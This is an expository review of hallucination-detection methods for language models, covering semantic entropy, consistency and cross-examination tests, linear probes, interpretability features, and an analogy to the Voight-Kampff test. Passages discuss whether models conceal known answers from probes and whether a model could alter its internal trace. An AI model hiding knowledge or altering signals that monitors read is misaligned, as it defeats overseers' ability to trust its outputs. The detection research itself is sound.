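Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions, without giving the models any source text. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's last hidden state. In all four scores, every wrong answer counts as one to detect, including the consistent errors that the method isn't meant to catch.

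The grouping step also makes mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". GPT-3.5 put these answers in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the day, so the method wrongly flagged them even though they were consistent.

Long texts need an extra step, since a resampled paragraph may cover different facts without contradicting the first. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then collected three new answers to every question and averaged the entropies for each claim. This separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

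The method requires ten additional answers per question plus the grouping, which takes up to 18 implication checks if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ. In Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?*, the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch acknowledges the trade-off but thinks the extra sampling is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues mention probes that predict semantic entropy from hidden states as an alternative that needs less computation.

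### When a model repeats its mistake

When the method came out, Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged its main gap in a University of Oxford announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Researchers have since tried to measure how large the gap is.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. No agreement threshold can catch these errors without also flagging every correct answer that the model repeats ten times.

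The share of errors that stay the same across repeated answers is much higher among a model's most confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. When the researchers sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7, 68% of these errors stayed the same. They also compared five models fresh from pretraining with versions that had gone through later training, using 22,267 questions. The later training raised the share of questions with such an error from at most 0.5% to between 2.5% and 9.3%. The increase was at least tenfold for all five models in this comparison, but smaller in some of the study's other tests, such as about fourfold for Qwen3-8B when both versions received the same bare prompts.

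Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the pretrained models and 0.51 on the later versions, which is barely better than guessing. These figures come from an analysis of very confident answers, which vary little when repeated and so give an agreement test little to measure. Farquhar and colleagues found an average of 0.790 on models that had also been through later training. It is more plausible that semantic entropy still catches hesitant errors, and that later training turns some hesitant errors into confident ones, than that the method is useless on any finished product.

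Sampling at a higher temperature doesn't seem to solve the problem. Raising it from 0.7 to 1 with a version of Mistral 7B lowered the share of confident errors that persisted from 68% to 44%, but the AUROC of a simple agreement score rose only from 0.54 to 0.55, perhaps because right answers also became less stable.

Long answers add another difficulty because the model generates each claim from text that includes its earlier claims. After naming the wrong university in a biography, for example, a model may give a false graduation year with little uncertainty. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. It was 28–34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first claim in a run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first claims.

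Some researchers now use agreement as one signal among many. *BEACON* (2026) combines 31 features, including semantic entropy, the consistency of the model's chains of thought and the stability of its answers under paraphrase. This combination reached an AUROC of 0.825 in its best run, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.579 for checks modelled on SelfCheckGPT. All three figures come from BEACON's own benchmark, so the gap may be larger or smaller on other questions.

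*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* instead retrains the model on several differently worded answers to each question. The aim is to make its answers vary more when it is unsure, so that guesses are not mistaken for knowledge.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

Agreement tests can also fail in the opposite direction, when a model has learned the facts but its answers still vary. Suppose a tester asks when John Adams was born. One John Adams was the second US president, born on 30 October 1735, and another is a composer, born on 15 February 1947. A model that has learned both dates might give each of them half the time. Its semantic entropy would be 0.69, the same as for a model that gave two wrong dates equally often.

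Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy doesn't distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the question or the data.

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested how ambiguity affects six uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy, on five open models. On clear questions, high uncertainty went with a high error rate, but on ambiguous questions the error rate was similar whether uncertainty was high or low. One of their ambiguous questions is what type of rock is most common in the Earth's crust, since the answer is granite under the continents and mafic rock under the oceans. Such questions are common even in datasets that people treat as unambiguous, and they make up about 16% of TriviaQA.

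Tomov and colleagues proved in 2025 that agreement-based measures are guaranteed to track a lack of knowledge only when the question is completely unambiguous. Other work from that year, however, found that entropy and consistency still worked on questions with several answers, while the model's stated confidence did not.

Researchers have tried three ways to separate ignorance from ambiguity.

Hou and colleagues (2024) proposed generating several clarified versions of a question and answering each one. For example, a question asking for a date in John Adams's life could refer to the president or to another John Adams. If the model knows the dates for both, the entropy of its answers drops from 0.69 to 0 when the question specifies the president, so all of the original variation came from ambiguity. If the model is guessing, the dates still vary after the clarification.

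**Show the model an earlier answer.** Yadkori and colleagues (2024) put a previous answer into the prompt and ask again. The idea is that a model which knows of two valid answers will keep giving both, while a model with no settled answer will be swayed by the one it has just read. The measure is the mutual information between the first answer *a* and the second answer *b*:

MI = Σ P(*a*, *b*) ln [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

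Two models might each split their answers evenly between two dates. If a model's second answer is independent of its first, the mutual information between them is 0. If the model sees its first answer in the prompt and repeats it 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.37 nats. The method requires several rounds of prompting, and its assumption can fail. For example, seeing "1735" in the prompt might lead a well-informed model to conclude that the question is about the president.

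Staliūnaitė and colleagues train one error predictor for clear questions and another for ambiguous ones, then weight the two using a separate classifier's estimate of how likely the question is to be ambiguous. For some uncertainty measures, adding ambiguity information improved error prediction by more than 10 points on a scale where 100 means rejecting wrong answers in a perfect order. But ambiguity is hard to detect from the answers alone. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.73 for the hidden state of a middle layer.

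Some clear questions have many right answers, and a model may know only some of them. Wen, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models through Semi-open-ended Question Answering*, asked GPT-4 for 953 lists, such as the animals unique to Australia, and twice requested more items for each. GPT-4 gave an average of 52 answers per question. The first three quarters of a list were usually common knowledge, but 40% of the items in the last quarter were wrong or impossible to verify. If ten samples each named a different Australian animal, their semantic entropy would be at its maximum even though all ten could be right. For questions like this, a tester has to check the items one at a time.

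### Changing the wording

All the tests so far repeat the question word for word and rely on random sampling for variation. A tester can instead remove the randomness and change the wording, as Jacomy and Borra (2024) did with questions about birth dates in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*. They used every combination of five small changes to a prompt, such as replacing "date" with "day" or dropping the capital letter at the start, to produce 32 prompts with the same meaning. They put all 32 to seven models, two of which they ran twice, for 128 people from Wikipedia's lists for Portland (Oregon), France, Japan and Ethiopia. They ran all 36,864 queries with the temperature at or near zero.

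The consistency score is the chance that two answers picked at random from the 32 are the same. If 50% of the answers gave one date, 30% a second and 20% a third, the score would be 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38%. GPT-4, the best model, averaged 70.5%. Across all the models, dates were more consistent for people with more Wikipedia views, with a correlation of 0.72.

GPT-4 gave the right date 54.4% of the time overall, but 90.8% of the time for people whose date was the same under all 32 prompts. Consistency was therefore a useful sign of knowledge in GPT-4, although almost one in ten of the consistent dates was still wrong. It was close to worthless in Falcon-7B, a small open model that was perfectly consistent about 20 people and right about only one of them. These models are from 2023, so the percentages are outdated, but the difference between the models shows that a tester has to check how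 well consistency indicates knowledge in each model before relying on it.

The procedure resembles the re-elicitation test of Kim and colleagues, except that one deviating answer counts against the model. In their test, one right answer under any wording shows that the model can recall the fact.

### Cross-examination

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had a second model, the examiner, look for contradictions by asking about related facts as well as rewording the question. In their example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the god of marriage is, the model answers Hymenaeus, and when it asks who Zeus's wife was, the model answers Hera. The examiner then rejects the original claim.

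The examiner first writes questions about the claim, then reads the replies and asks follow-up questions for up to five turns, and finally declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it reaches no clear verdict, which happened in 9–15% of cases, the claim counts as rejected. Examinations involved six or seven questions on average.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on up to 1,000 questions from each of four sets. In one version, ChatGPT was both the examiner and the model being examined, and a claim failed if at least two of three examinations rejected it. This caught 76–84% of the false claims, and 82–87% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18–36% of the false claims. Three examinations take about 20 questions per claim, plus the examiner's own work, so the method takes more computation than drawing ten short samples.

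Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations and found that when the examiner accepted a false claim, the model being questioned had given at least one other false answer in about 80% of cases. They suggest that the model had learned false facts that were consistent with each other, so the examiner had no contradiction to find. In a separate test, they told the models to give false answers on purpose, and ChatGPT as examiner rejected 87–99% of these. Those answers were easier to catch, probably because they conflicted with what the model would otherwise have answered.

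It is also unclear how much of the success comes from finding contradictions. The examiner may reject a claim because it would have answered differently, regardless of the replies.

### An agent that looks for the boundary

In the tests above, somebody has to choose the questions. Wang and Lu (2026) automate that step in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, using reinforcement learning to train an agent to find questions on both sides of a model's knowledge boundary. GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, writes the questions, and three models with six or seven billion parameters answer them.

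After each question, the program computes the entropy of the answering model's token probabilities. This measures uncertainty within a single answer, so the method doesn't compare repeated answers or group them by meaning. The agent's reward is the size of the change from the previous answer's entropy, which encourages it to look for sharp rises or falls in uncertainty. Wang and Lu class a question as within the model's knowledge if the entropy is 40 or less and beyond it if the entropy is 170 or more. Of more than 2,000 answers, about 20% fell between these thresholds.

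In a comparison of 1,000 runs of up to 50 questions each, the agent reliably found questions with an entropy below 40, but more slowly than human experts. Questions drawn at random from a popular science book did not reach that level within 50 rounds.

It is doubtful that the two thresholds mark a knowledge boundary. The questions classed as within the model's knowledge include one asking which treaty ended the Russo-Persian War. Those classed as beyond it include "Are there limits to human creativity?" and a question about the challenges telemedicine might face. Neither of these last two has a single answer for a model to know, so the high entropy may reflect the many acceptable replies.

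Length may matter as well. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the entropy of one token can't exceed 11.5 nats, so a score of 170 must be a sum over many tokens, and long answers will tend to score higher than short ones. A question about creativity may therefore score higher than one about a treaty partly because it calls for an essay rather than a name. A model that confidently named the wrong treaty could also score below 40, and the agent would then record that the model can answer the question.

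## Signals in the model's internal activity

When a model confidently names the wrong treaty, its answer looks just like one it has learned. Its hidden states may still differ depending on whether it is recalling a fact or guessing, and a probe learns to detect that difference.

### How to build a probe

Suppose a tester wants to detect a model's wrong answers about birthdays. The usual recipe has four steps:

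1. Put a few thousand questions to the model.
2. Check each answer against the true date, and label it 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Record one hidden state per answer, always from the same layer and the same position in the text, such as the last token of the answer.
4. Find a set of weights that predicts the labels from the hidden states.

If the hidden state consists of the numbers *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, the probe's estimate is

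P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), where *s* = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

The weighted sum *s* can be any number, and the logistic function converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if a hidden state had just three numbers, 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5, −0.5 and 2 and a constant *b* of −1, the sum would be 1.2 + 0.6 + 1 − 1 = 1.8, which gives an 86% chance that the answer is wrong. In this method, which statisticians call logistic regression, training adjusts the weights and the constant to lower the same kind of penalty that pretraining uses.

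In a model with seven billion parameters, a hidden state contains about 4,000 numbers. With so many inputs, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training examples and then fail on new ones. Testers therefore score the probe on answers it wasn't trained on. They also usually add a penalty for large weights, called regularisation, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns.

Studies use different layers and token positions. *PARALLAX* (2026), for instance, averages the hidden states of all the tokens in a response at each of four upper layers.

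### True and false statements

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced an early detector of this kind, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). Its classifier is a small neural network with three intermediate layers instead of the recipe's single weighted sum, but it ends in the same logistic function. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on statements they supplied instead of on the model's own answers.

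They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they turned a row of a table into a true sentence, such as one giving hydrogen's atomic number as 1. They then made a false sentence by using the value from another row, such as 34. They ran every sentence through two models and recorded the hidden state at the last word. The classifier trained on five topics and was tested on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about cities. These were its average accuracies:

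| Layer (of 32) | OPT-6.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65% | 83% |
| 20 | 71% | 81% |
| 24 | 69% | 76% |
| 28 | 65% | 73% |
| 32 | 64% | 71% |

About half the sentences were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. OPT-6.7B itself was right only 54% of the time when asked whether the sentences were true, with three or five solved examples in the prompt. The same kind of classifier also reached 54% when it used representations of the sentences from BERT, a different language model. That suggests the wording alone doesn't reveal whether a sentence is true, but this is a fairly weak check because BERT is smaller and older.

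SAPLMA did less well on sentences that OPT-6.7B had written. On 245 of these, using the best layer, it had an AUROC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 64%, or 71% after the researchers set aside some sentences to choose a better threshold. GPT-4 got 84% right just by reading the sentences.

A more basic limitation is that the labels record only whether a sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell acknowledge that detecting whether a model is sure may be more useful in practice.

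### Simple probes and elaborate ones

A simpler classifier than SAPLMA's neural network may be enough. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared logistic regression with 12 more elaborate designs of their own, which tested ideas such as tracking how hidden states change from layer to layer. None of the 12 did better than logistic regression. The comparison used three models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of supplied answers, some factual and some hallucinated. One set covers popular misconceptions and the other two consist of dialogues.

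They also measured how much of the signal comes from a single direction. Let μ₀ be the average hidden state for factual answers and μ₁ the average for hallucinated ones. They call the difference, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, the mean shift. The simplest detector scores each answer by how far its hidden state lies along δ.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression after removing δ | 0.50 |
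| SAPLMA's neural network | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression without regularisation | 0.93 |
| Logistic regression with regularisation | 0.95 |

Detection falls to chance without δ, but δ alone isn't enough. Suppose one number in the hidden state is higher on average after false answers but also rises with answer length, while a second number depends only on length. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a cleaner signal, even though the second by itself can't distinguish true answers from false ones. Unlike the difference between two averages, logistic regression can find such a combination.

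Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method, makes this correction explicitly by using the weights *w* = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ describes how the numbers vary together. Lee and colleagues used a version that estimates Σ cautiously and got an AUROC of 0.92, which closes about 73% of the gap between δ alone and regularised logistic regression. They also trained a neural network on the best layer, and it scored within 0.002 of logistic regression, so most of what the elaborate designs might have captured was linear.

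These scores come from a controlled benchmark, and the direction doesn't carry over to a model's own answers. On 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B generated, the δ from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. This small trial doesn't show how well a simple probe trained on generated answers would do.

For generated text, the case for simple classifiers is weaker. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liang and Wang in which small neural networks beat linear probes at flagging individual tokens. In *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) combine changes in the hidden states across layers with output probabilities in a nonlinear classifier, and report that it beats other methods based on internal activity on four sets of tasks. They designed it mainly to detect "confused" hallucinations, where the model's internal activity is unstable, but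 it is also meant to detect "stubborn" ones, where the layers settle on an answer too early. If the signal for stubborn hallucinations is reliable, it could help catch errors that agreement tests miss. Regularised logistic regression is still the baseline a new design should have to beat, because it needs little computation and often performs best.

### Before the answer and after it

A model can write a sentence that a probe then marks as false. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that this happens partly because the model can't revise a token once it has written it. In their example, a model puts Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, in "the republic of Niger". After writing "the republic of", the model can't finish the sentence correctly, because Morocco is a kingdom.

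A probe can't detect this slip before the answer, because the model hasn't made it yet. Researchers can probe at the last token of the question to test whether the model is about to guess, or at the end of the answer to test whether that answer is wrong. P(IK) and P(True) differ in the same way.

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, its hidden state just before each answer would have been essentially the same, because the question was the same. A probe at that point would have given all three attempts the same score, while a probe at the end of the answer could have scored 3 July and 15 June differently. The practical advantage of the earlier probe is that a program can use its score to decline or start a web search before the model writes anything.

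Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tested both positions. Their probes predict semantic entropy, so they don't need anyone to check which answers are correct. For each training question, they did the following:

1. Generate the model's most likely answer and store a hidden state from just before or at the end of it.
2. Sample ten answers at a temperature of 1 and compute their semantic entropy.
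3. Label the entropy high or low, using the cutoff that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61 and 2.30, the cutoff would fall between 0.33 and 1.61.
4. Train logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state.

Only training requires the ten samples. On a new question, the probe reads one hidden state, at almost no extra cost.

The probes worked on five models and four sets of questions, and they could predict semantic entropy even before the model generated the first token of its answer. They were worse at detecting wrong answers than methods that drew ten samples, but on new sets of questions they did better than probes trained on correctness labels. Kossen and colleagues suggest this is because semantic entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it.

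A probe trained to predict semantic entropy shares the main weakness of semantic entropy itself. If a model gives the same wrong birthday ten times, the training label is "low entropy", and the probe learns to treat similar hidden states as safe.

### A reading that needs no training

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no trained probe. The prompt contains a question and tells the model to say whether it can answer accurately, using only "Yes" or "No". The researchers then calculate the probability of "Yes" without generating a reply, by converting the model's hidden states into scores for the two words, as the logit lens does.

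They do this at every layer for the last few tokens of the prompt, producing a grid of probabilities. Their measure, Internal Confidence, is a weighted average that gives the most weight to the corner of the grid for the last layer and last token. Along each side of the grid, the weight *d* steps from that corner is proportional to exp(−*d*²), so the last layer gets 72% of the weight, the layer below it 27% and the one below that 1%.

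Tests of the method used two sets of factual questions and one set of school maths problems. A question counted as within a model's knowledge if the model's most likely answer was right.

| Model | Average AUROC, last layer and token only | Average AUROC, Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.67 |

These scores are modest. Internal Confidence reached between 0.65 and 0.72 on the trivia questions alone, while the predictor Kadavath and colleagues trained had reached 0.86 on trivia with a much larger model.

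The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. On the maths problems, it took 0.3 seconds per question with the Qwen model, compared with 152 seconds for semantic entropy, and its AUROC was higher (0.67 against 0.60). Chen and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their method still performs worse than methods that examine the answer.

Internal Confidence can also rank questions fairly well while being badly calibrated. With Qwen on trivia, its calibration error was about 27 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a plain average of the grid, though the average had a lower AUROC. Internal Confidence is therefore better suited to deciding which questions need a web search than to giving users a confidence figure. In one trial, Phi-3 used search results only when its Internal Confidence fell below a threshold, and with a well-chosen threshold it could skip some searches without losing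 accuracy.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

AUROCs like these don't show how much information the hidden states add beyond the visible output, or what in them indicates an error. Part of the signal seems to be whether the model recognises the name in the question.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's hidden state at each token as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can identify, such as a topic.

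The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones:

separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

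To find a feature for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. In both cases, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of name and chose the top one, so it had to work for every type, including players and songs.

In Gemma 2 2B, one of the resulting features responds to familiar names such as LeBron James. The other responds to unfamiliar ones such as Wilson Brown, an invented player, and to altered titles such as "20 Angry Men". The best features were in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The unknown-name features were more active, and the known-name features less active.

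Next, they changed the features while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the unknown-name feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown when it would otherwise have declined.

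These experiments are stronger evidence than a probe's score because they show that the feature affects the answer and isn't just correlated with it. However, the changes were very large, about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the pretrained-only version of the model, yet changing them affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that later training made refusals depend on a familiarity signal the model already had. The signal also seems to affect recall. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced later layers' attention to the name, and the model normally retrieves facts about a name through this attention.

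Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote a "can't answer" reply are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, so the "can't answer" features stay active and it declines to name his sport. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

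Making Claude refuse was harder. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan only sometimes made Claude sound unsure, and activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make it decline. Familiarity influences whether Claude answers, but other parts of the model must matter too. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

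### A familiar name with unknown facts

A mechanism that responds to names will fail when a model recognises the name but hasn't learned the fact. For example, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer.

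Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's, and these had suppressed the default refusal. When the researchers weakened those features enough, Claude declined to name a paper instead of giving a false answer. The opposite intervention had produced a false answer about Batkin.

Something similar may explain DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Kalai, though confirming this would take the same kind of analysis of DeepSeek-V3.

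The way Ferrando and colleagues chose their features has the same limitation. They counted a name as known if the model got two facts about the person right, even if it got all the others wrong. The features therefore indicate whether the model has learned something about a name, but give little information about which facts.

Another signal, tied more closely to the question, comes from the hidden state just before a chat model answers. In tests that left out questions the models declined, the best feature in an earlier Gemma model with two billion parameters separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. A detector based on this feature would still miss many wrong answers. In ordinary text, the feature is active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it might represent something like "unknown"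 in general.

### Why a probe can beat the model's own answer

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cognitive Dissonance* that a probe that identifies the truth more often than the model does often does so because it is better calibrated on questions where the answer is uncertain. The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper implies instead that the model knows the right answer and conceals it.

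They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on questions with two possible answers. They compared the answer to which the model gave the higher probability with the one that a linear probe rated more likely to be correct. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

| Questions | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% |
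| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The probe did better on all three sets. Liu and colleagues then looked at how confident the model and the probe were when they disagreed, and sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- "Model confabulation", in their sense of the term: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- "Heterogeneity": the model and the probe are each better on different questions.
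- "Deception": the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They use the word for consistency with earlier work and don't mean that the model has any intention to deceive.

Only the last kind looks like concealment. It was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most other disagreements, the model or the probe was unsure.

A probe can be more accurate than the model without uncovering hidden knowledge. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% whenever it has little evidence, although the right answer to half of these questions is "no". A probe trained on labeled examples can learn to correct for this bias. On some of the questions, it will rate "no" as 55% likely, and it will be right slightly more often than the model, even though the model had no hidden, confident answer to them.

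The probe also had the advantage of training on many labeled examples, while the model received none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, the trained model beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. SAPLMA had a similar advantage over OPT-6.7B, since it was trained on thousands of labeled sentences, while OPT-6.7B's prompt contained at most five.

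The probe also didn't capture all of the model's knowledge. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six combinations of model and question set, and raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%.

Liu and colleagues tested two small models that are now very old, using only linear probes and a single prompt format for each experiment, so their results can't rule out concealment in newer models. The results do show that a probe's higher accuracy is poor evidence of concealment. Stronger evidence would be many questions where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, and few where the probe is confidently wrong.

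A right answer can also lose out inside the model for ordinary mechanical reasons. Ruscio and Thompson, who found readable traces of right answers behind many wrong ones, describe the choice of the first token in terms of a margin:

*M* = (score of the right token) − (score of its strongest rival)

The model picks the wrong token when *M* is negative. A rival token can start with an advantage just because it is a common word, although removing the effect of word frequency rarely restored the right answer. The model also sometimes answered a question correctly in one format but failed when the prompt put the same question in another. Copying internal activity from the successful prompt into the failing one increased support for the right answer. In these cases, the model had failed to recall an answer that it could give when the format changed.

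## The idea of a physiological test, after the Voight-Kampff test

A probe reads something that a model computes but doesn't write. Philip K. Dick imagined a test for people based on the same principle in his 1968 novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, and the 1982 film *Blade Runner* made it famous. Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter, uses the test to tell androids from humans. He asks provocative questions and gives more weight to the subject's involuntary bodily reactions than to the answers. The novel spells the test's name Voigt-Kampff, and the film spells it Voight-Kampff.

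### The test in the novel and the film

In the novel, one instrument measures tension in the eye muscles and another measures the widening of small blood vessels in the face, as in a blush. Deckard explains that blushing is involuntary. Many of his questions involve cruelty to animals, which shocks the story's humans but not the androids, who lack empathy. The film's version monitors the pupils and reaction time, according to Nautilus' *The Science Behind “Blade Runner”’s Voight-Kampff Test* (2017).

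In the novel, people with schizophrenia might also fail the test, because a "flattening of affect" can dull their emotional reactions, as the blog post *Do I Dream of Schizophrenic Sheep?* (2009) explains. Deckard kills the androids he identifies, so a false positive could lead him to kill a human.

The company that makes the newest androids exploits this doubt. Deckard tests Rachael, who claims to be the company's heiress, and concludes that she is an android. Fandom's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* recounts that the company then tells him she is a schizoid human, which would invalidate the test. Deckard tries once more, remarking that his briefcase is made of human baby hide. In the novel, the dials "gyrate frantically", but only after a pause. A human would have reacted at once, so he concludes that Rachael is an android.

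### What carries over to a language model

As in the Voight-Kampff test, someone testing a language model can choose the questions and read a response that isn't part of the answer, in this case the model's hidden states. But Deckard measures empathy to find out whether he is talking to a machine, while the person testing a language model already knows it is one and wants to find out whether it has learned a particular fact.

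Deckard is judging one subject, so all his questions count towards the same verdict. Someone testing a language model has to judge each fact separately, because the model may have learned one person's birthday and not another's. To collect more evidence about a fact, the tester has to ask about it in other ways.

A model also has no equivalent of Rachael's pause. In *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, Gamal Eldin (2026) points out that the computation behind each token depends on the model's design and the length of the text, not on whether the token is right. The model therefore takes as long to produce a wrong date as a right one. Models that write a chain of thought may spend more tokens on harder questions, but Gamal Eldin didn't measure this.

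Finally, a language model's hidden states produce its answers, whereas a blush only accompanies a person's answer. A tester therefore has more to measure in a model, but anything that changes the model's answers, such as further training, may also change the test's measurements.

For a test of this kind to work, four things would have to be true:

1. Ignorance leaves a trace in the model's internal activity.
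2. Well-chosen questions bring the trace out.
3. The trace tells the tester more than the visible output does.
4. The model can't alter the trace.

### Whether ignorance leaves a trace

On the Effective Altruism Forum, IvY (2026) argues that no such trace can exist, because a model has no memory of earlier sessions, no outside source to consult and no log of how it generated its text. IvY concludes that nothing inside the model can distinguish a recalled fact from a plausible invention, and calls this limit a "formal ceiling". The argument came out of exchanges between two Claude models and involves no measurements of internal activity.

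Many probes distinguish recalled answers from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.5, so the two do not look the same inside a model. The argument also conflates whether the hidden states differ with whether the model can report the difference. The states can differ without any log, since they usually produce a wider spread of probable dates when the model is guessing. IvY's appendix allows that the ceiling may be "potentially transparent from without", and a tester with a probe examines the model from outside.

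In a small experiment, IvY also gave one model a description of its supposed blind zones and told it to flag questions that fell in them. The model flagged four of five questions, while a model without the description flagged none. All five were about the model itself, such as why it had chosen a particular word, so the result has little bearing on questions about outside facts, such as birthdays or treaties. IvY acknowledges that a prompt that merely mentioned uncertainty might have had the same effect.

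Gamal Eldin made a similar claim about token probabilities in an earlier version of the paper, concluding that their entropy gives no signal of whether an answer is right, but withdrew it in the version of November 2026. Gamal Eldin now separates descriptive uncertainty, which carries information about errors, from regulatory uncertainty, which changes the system's parameters or the energy it uses. Gamal Eldin argues that current models have at most descriptive uncertainty while they answer, but a tester needs only that kind.

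The paper's measurements could still look like evidence against a trace. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 maths problems at each of three levels:

| Problems | Right answers | Average token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | 95.0% | 0.172 |
| Intermediate competition maths | 81.9% | 0.167 |
| Hardest competition maths | 61.8% | 0.186 |

Accuracy falls by a third while average entropy hardly changes, but entropy could still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Suppose that on one set of questions, 90% of answers are right, with an entropy of 0.10, and the rest are wrong, with an entropy of 1.00. On a harder set, 60% are right, with an entropy of 0.05, and the rest are wrong, with an entropy of 0.40. Both sets average 0.19, yet every wrong answer has a higher entropy than every right one, so the AUROC is 1. Gamal Eldin makes the same point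 in general terms and hasn't yet reported results for individual answers. The reported averages also cover every token of a long solution, which would dilute any signal in the answer itself.

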